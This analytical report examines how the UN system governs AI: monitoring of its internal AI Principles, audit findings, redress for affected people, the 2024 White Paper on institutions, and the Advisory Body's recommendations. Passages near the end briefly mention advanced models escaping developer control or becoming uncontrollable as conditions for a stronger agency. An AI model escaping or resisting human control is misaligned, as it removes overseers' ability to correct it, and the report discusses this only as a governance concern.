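When the Programmes Committee discussed the draft Principles in July 2022, members asked for monitoring and enforcement. The UN system has neither for the Principles as a whole. The usual defence is that the Board has no authority over the agencies and that their work differs too much for uniform checks. This defence has some merit. For example, the organization that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to detect suspected explosions, while UNICEF has piloted a system that looks for fraud in cash payments.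 A sensible review of UNICEF's system would concentrate on families wrongly suspected of fraud, which is not an issue when detecting nuclear tests.

This justifies different safeguards but not the lack of common reporting. The Board could invite every organization to publish the same few facts about its high-risk systems without gaining any power over them. More than 50 entities already voluntarily send ITU project descriptions. Some organizations would refuse or give evasive answers, which would also be informative.

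Auditors are the other possible check. The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits and evaluates the UN Secretariat, and its *Evaluation of Digital Transformation in the United Nations Secretariat* (2026) comes closest to the subject. The evaluation covered 41 Secretariat offices from 2020 to mid-2025, excluding peacekeeping missions, and surveyed 2,259 staff. Thirty-seven offices reported 1,217 digital initiatives, of which OIOS classed only 1.5%, or about 18, as AI-assisted. The evaluation did not test compliance with the Principles, but its findings on digital projects in general suggest that many offices would struggle to demonstrate it.

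Of 28 initiatives examined closely, ten tracked user activity, such as logins, and nine collected user feedback, but only two used surveys or evaluations. Seven had no clear performance indicators. Login counts don't show whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than another. Only five of the 28 had features for people with disabilities, which suggests that the principles on fairness and inclusion are poorly applied.

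Funding is part of the explanation. According to OIOS, most initiatives depended on temporary funding from outside the core budget, and tools often stagnated or closed when a project ended. Under the Principles, an organization should monitor a system for as long as it is in use, which is hard to do after project funding ends. Of the staff who answered a question about funding for digital work, 54% considered the funding insufficient.

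No UN oversight body appears to have published an audit specifically about AI. The Joint Inspection Unit, an independent body that examines organizations across the UN system, has a study of digital transformation in its 2026 work programme. The study could cover how agencies apply the Principles, though its title does not indicate that it will.

Until one does, staff are probably the best source of warnings, because they see how a system behaves in practice. Their federation, FICSA, took part in the task force's meetings. Smith reports that staff at several agencies have raised concerns about their jobs, and that some at UNHCR have asked about the environmental cost of AI tools and the safe storage of vulnerable people's data. The Principles cover the last two concerns. The accountability principle also calls for whistle-blower protection, which an organization could provide without waiting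 for a common monitoring system.

### Redress for people outside the UN

Employees can also take employment disputes to an administrative tribunal, such as the UN Dispute Tribunal. A family wrongly denied aid because of an AI model's output cannot use that tribunal, and the agency's legal immunity generally prevents the family from suing in national courts.

Immunity can protect the people whose data an agency holds, and AI makes that protection more important. WIPO's checklist includes a question about where a supplier stores data, partly because of the organization's privileges and immunities. If any court or police force in the country where a refugee agency works could open its files, a government could use them to find people who had fled from it. The case for immunity is therefore strong when it protects the people in the files, but much weaker when it only lets an agency avoid explaining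 a mistake to them.

The UN has accepted that its immunity obliges it to provide appropriate ways of settling private-law disputes to which it is a party, as the 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities requires. Whether a refusal of aid counts as such a dispute is unclear. An agency could avoid the question by letting applicants appeal to someone outside the programme that uses the model, who can change the decision and order back payments. It could set this up in its own AI policy without giving up its immunity.

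## What the 2024 White Paper says about existing institutions

The Principles concern the UN's own use of AI. In the 2024 White Paper, UN organizations described which of their institutions, treaties and standards governments could use to govern AI in general.

### Why the UN system wrote it

In July 2023 the Secretary-General told the Security Council that he would convene an advisory board on options for global AI governance, according to *Security Council Debates AI's Impacts on Peace, Sustainable Development*, a report by the think tank IISD. The existing bodies discussed as models included the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). UN organizations had inside knowledge of such bodies, and some stood to gain or lose influence if governments created a new one for AI.

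The Programmes Committee and the Management Committee discussed the subject in Copenhagen on 4 October 2023, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the HLCP-HLCM Joint Session* (2023). Besides the work on internal use that led to the Management Committee's task force, they wanted a paper on institutions and international norms that could apply to AI governance, and they asked the Working Group for a first draft by the end of the year. The paper was meant to inform the UN's internal discussions and the Secretary-General's new High-level Advisory Body on AI ("the Advisory Body"), whose co-chairs received preliminary findings in December.

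Sources give different dates for the approval because the Programmes Committee approved the paper in two steps. At its session on 11 and 12 March 2024, it approved the draft subject to members' final comments, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its forty-seventh session* (2024). It gave final approval on 16 April, after a consultation across the UN system. The advance version of the Board's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* (2024) carries the April date, while the Board's web page of the same title mentions only the March session. The Board later endorsed the paper electronically, outside its session of 2 and 3 May, according to its summary.

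### How the Working Group matched functions to institutions

The official text, the UN Chief Executives Board's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), rests on a survey of 57 UN entities, of which 45 replied. The Working Group then interviewed ten of them for 45 to 60 minutes each and read outside proposals for new AI bodies. It separated four functions of governance and described a few institutions that perform each one in other fields:

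| Function | Main institutions examined | Lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity | Independent assessments make it easier for states to agree on action |
| Agreeing on norms and standards | ITU, UNESCO, the International Labour Organization, the UN Environment Programme | Governments, companies and others should take part from the start |
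| Coordinating rules, monitoring and enforcement | ICAO, IAEA, the International Maritime Organization | Audits offer useful lessons, but AI is far more dispersed than aircraft or nuclear material |
| Meeting development needs | CERN, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, UNDP | Countries should pool costs and adapt programmes to local needs |

The Working Group also collected more than 50 legal and policy instruments and sorted them into three groups. Some, such as the UNESCO Recommendation, deal with AI directly. Others cover related subjects such as data protection, and the rest are general texts that could apply to AI, including the main human rights treaties.

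The Working Group matched functions to institutions by describing what each institution does. For example, it explained how ICAO audits states and then considered what designers of AI audits could learn. It did not rate the institutions, and it disclaimed any "qualitative assessment" of the instruments. This is a reasonable way to make an inventory, but it gives governments little help in deciding whether an existing body could do a particular job for AI better than a new one.

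### Aviation, the ozone layer and particle physics

ICAO is the most instructive example because it has no power to enforce its rules. Its Council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds majority, and each member state must comply or notify ICAO of any differences. Companies can comment on the standards but have no vote. ICAO audits how well states supervise aviation, and many countries have written its standards into national law. The main pressure to comply comes from other states. US authorities, for example, can refuse entry to a flight that does not meet ICAO standards, so a country that neglects safety risks losing its air links.

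The White Paper gives two reasons why the aviation approach would be hard to repeat for AI. First, states have spent decades agreeing on what makes an aircraft safe, and an aircraft cannot fly until it meets those criteria. Companies, by contrast, release AI models while governments still disagree about safety thresholds. Second, AI is decentralized and sometimes open-source. The second reason probably matters more, because governments could eventually agree on thresholds. A government can turn away an aircraft, but it has no comparable control over a model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. The aviation approach could still work for AI that a known company provides as an online service, because a government can threaten to shut the company out of its market.

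The Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, was the first treaty every country ratified. The Working Group attributes its success to scientific and political consensus, cooperation with industry and a specific task, such as replacing chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators. It suggests looking for similarly narrow topics in AI. Governments could separate uses such as climate modelling from commercial and military ones and agree on the easier cases first.

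But a refrigerator maker could replace a harmful chemical and still sell refrigerators. A general-purpose AI model has no single harmful ingredient to replace, and the same model can help both a climate researcher and a military planner. Governments could agree on how to use AI in climate research without deciding anything about the model itself.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is not a UN body, but it began with a UNESCO resolution in 1950, and UNESCO helped governments negotiate its founding convention. Its 23 member states share annual costs of more than 1 billion Swiss francs, which few could afford alone, and it opens its research to others. The Working Group wants countries to pool money similarly for public-interest AI. It notes that in 2022 companies produced 32 significant machine learning models, while universities produced only three.

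The Working Group's cost estimate makes this argument look weaker than it is. The Working Group took its figure of $2.4 million to $4 million for training a large language model from a March 2023 news article, and many governments could pay that without help. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, mentions a company in the global South that spent $70 million on one three-month training run. CERN's openness is harder to copy than its budget, because physicists can publish their results without much danger, whereas the Working Group itself warns that malicious users can exploit open-source AI.

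### Findings, recommendations and gaps

The Working Group's central finding is that no single institutional model suits every function, so several bodies should share the work. In its six general recommendations, it says AI governance should rest on international law, including human rights law, and draw on what the UN system already has. It recommends safeguards that fit the type of AI system and its use, and says effective governance should combine research, standards, capacity-building, monitoring and accountability. It also says governments should build on current initiatives and link AI governance to data governance.

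The Working Group makes nine specific recommendations for the UN system. It wants UN organizations to present their instruments as a single "toolbox", explain how existing law applies to AI, adopt or update internal AI policies, and connect the websites where they track AI policy. It also asks them to strengthen their expert networks, hire AI specialists, set up "sandboxes" for testing risk assessment methods, improve forecasting, and invest in skills and computing.

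The survey helps explain these priorities. Virtually all the entities put building the capacity of public administrations first. Most chose biased data, discrimination and the digital divide as risks. The survey also gives an early figure for internal rules. Of the 37 entities using or exploring AI, 76%, or about 28, said they had guidelines on its use, though these may have been much looser than a full AI policy.

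The largest gap in the existing norms on the paper's list is the lack of binding instruments specifically about AI. Using a draft of the list, the Advisory Body counted 27 instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. Older treaties can still apply to some new problems. A UN committee's 2019 guidelines on child sexual abuse material do not mention AI, but they cover images of children who do not exist, and therefore deepfakes. Biased recruitment software could fall under the convention on discrimination against women. But these treaties bind states, so a company is bound only if a state passes and enforces its own law.

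The Working Group also finds that no international procedure exists specifically for people harmed by AI, and that companies have no standard way to report on AI safety. It says an international committee could hear complaints from people who have exhausted the remedies in their own country. It sees "a case" for globally coordinated minimum safety standards and certification, especially for high-risk systems.

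The final recommendations include neither the complaints committee nor the minimum standards. The closest proposal is for sandboxes, where governments and others could develop common testing methods without having to make testing mandatory. UN organizations draft common texts cautiously, which may explain the omission. An agency can easily agree to publish a toolbox, but a certification system would need new powers, money and probably a decision by member states.

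The White Paper covers severe risks in even less detail. It opens by noting that world leaders have voiced concern about existential risks from AI (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future). Its annex on risks covers ten subjects, including opaque models, jobs and energy use, but not the loss of human control over advanced systems. On existential risks and complex AI-driven attacks on states, the Working Group concludes only that "further deliberations are needed" on whether the UN system can play a role.

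The 2024 White Paper considers how the UN could react quickly to an extreme incident, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. Its examples are the refugee agency's emergency funds, the Universal Postal Union's power to amend its lower-level rules twice a year, and an ITU procedure that can approve a standard in five weeks. Emergency money could help victims, but the postal and ITU procedures are far too slow for an attack already under way.

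### What the Advisory Body proposed instead

The Advisory Body worked from October 2023 to September 2024. Its members came from government, companies, universities and civil society and served in a personal capacity. They consulted widely, with more than 500 experts taking part in 18 thematic discussions. Where the Working Group mostly wanted better use of existing bodies, the Advisory Body recommended several additions:

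| Need | Working Group | Advisory Body |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific advice | Strengthen existing expert networks | An independent international scientific panel |
| Talks on policy | Use the UN's existing forums and power to convene | A policy dialogue twice a year |
| Standards | Continue the work of ITU and its partners | An exchange to compare standards and find gaps |
| Capacity | More investment by UN organizations | A network of training centres and a global fund |
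| Data | Link AI governance to existing work on data | A global framework for AI training data |
| Coordination | A shared toolbox and existing mechanisms | An AI office in the UN Secretariat |

The Advisory Body estimated that the fund would need $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies.

The two groups disagreed less than the table suggests. The Working Group's analysis supports an independent scientific panel, since it found that independent assessments give an issue legitimacy and help governments align. The Advisory Body declined to recommend a new AI agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, because it thought that nobody had yet made the case for one and that member states had little interest in an expensive organization. It also wanted its proposed office to borrow staff from ITU, UNESCO and others.

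Existing bodies have a stronger claim than a new agency to govern AI in fields they already regulate. The International Civil Aviation Organization was already discussing how AI safety fits its founding convention, and the World Health Organization had published guidance on evidence for AI-based medical devices. A new agency would have to learn aviation and medicine before it could improve on their work. It would also need a budget and a mandate, and negotiating new treaties takes years.

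The case for new bodies is strongest for general-purpose models, which do not belong to any one sector. The Advisory Body points out that UN agencies have specialized mandates and deal with specialized ministries. UNESCO works with those for education, science and culture, and ITU with those for telecommunications. If a model could help someone attack a power grid, or escaped its developer's control, it is not obvious which agency should act. Initiatives outside the UN do not fill this gap for most countries, since 118 states had joined none of the seven that the Advisory Body examined. On balance, existing agencies should keep responsibility for sector-specific rules, but advanced general-purpose models need a body whose main task is to assess them.

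It is harder to say whether such a body should also have inspectors. The IAEA verifies that states keep their promises on nuclear material and can report violations to the Security Council. The Advisory Body thought the comparison with AI was limited because AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, might be neither expensive nor difficult to hide. But it observed that the most advanced AI systems were becoming more expensive, even as any given system became cheaper. Inspection therefore looks more feasible for the largest models than for AI in general.

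The Advisory Body, unlike the Working Group, named conditions that might justify a stronger agency. These were the prospect of systems that nobody can control or contain, systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state, or signs of "superintelligence". It warned that waiting for a threat to emerge could leave too little time to respond, and suggested that the scientific panel keep watch.

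### Agencies assessing themselves

The White Paper is open to the obvious objection that UN organizations were judging their own usefulness. ITU and UNESCO, which co-led the Working Group, helped select the institutions for study. The survey asked entities about their own instruments, and the interviews were with those entities' own experts. The results are often flattering. The White Paper calls the UNESCO Recommendation "the first global gold standard on AI ethics", and the Working Group says that the organizations surveyed have "already tested" the functions of AI governance, although they tested most of these functions on subjects other than AI.

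Self-reporting also affected the annex's accuracy. The annex marks the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk, as binding, although states adopted it as voluntary. The Advisory Body's published version of the list does not mark it as binding.

The inventory still has value despite this objection, because agencies know their own treaties and procedures, and the Working Group was frank about the limits of the aviation and nuclear comparisons. But the objection is a good reason to distrust the paper's broader claim that the UN system is already well placed to govern AI, because the Working Group collected hardly any evidence of where existing institutions had failed. The Advisory Body may also have been biased, since the Secretary-General convened it and it recommended a new office that would report to him.

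### What the Advisory Body used and what followed

The Advisory Body used the White Paper. One of its members, Philip Thigo, discussed AI governance with the Programmes Committee at the March session. The Advisory Body's final report cites the paper's survey in a footnote and reproduces much of the list of instruments in a chart, based on a draft of 28 February 2024. But the Advisory Body drew a less favourable conclusion from the list. It took the number of documents as a sign that UN organizations were responding to AI, and also as evidence that they were doing so ad hoc, "without an overarching strategy". It used this lack of coordination to argue for a Secretariat office.

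The Advisory Body also influenced the Working Group, which took account of seven governance functions from the Advisory Body's interim report of December 2023. It is therefore difficult to tell which group originated an idea that appears in both final texts.

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in resolution 79/325. They resemble the Advisory Body's first two recommendations much more than anything the Working Group recommended. The panel has 40 members, within the Advisory Body's suggested range of 30 to 50, though the dialogue meets once a year instead of the suggested twice. There is no good reason to credit the White Paper with the panel even indirectly, since people were already discussing the IPCC as a model in July 2023, before the Working Group began.

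In November 2026 the Secretary-General called for a multilateral framework for AI risk. This means governments have still not settled the question of severe risks, which the Working Group deferred in 2024, but they now have a scientific panel to inform them and a regular meeting to discuss it.
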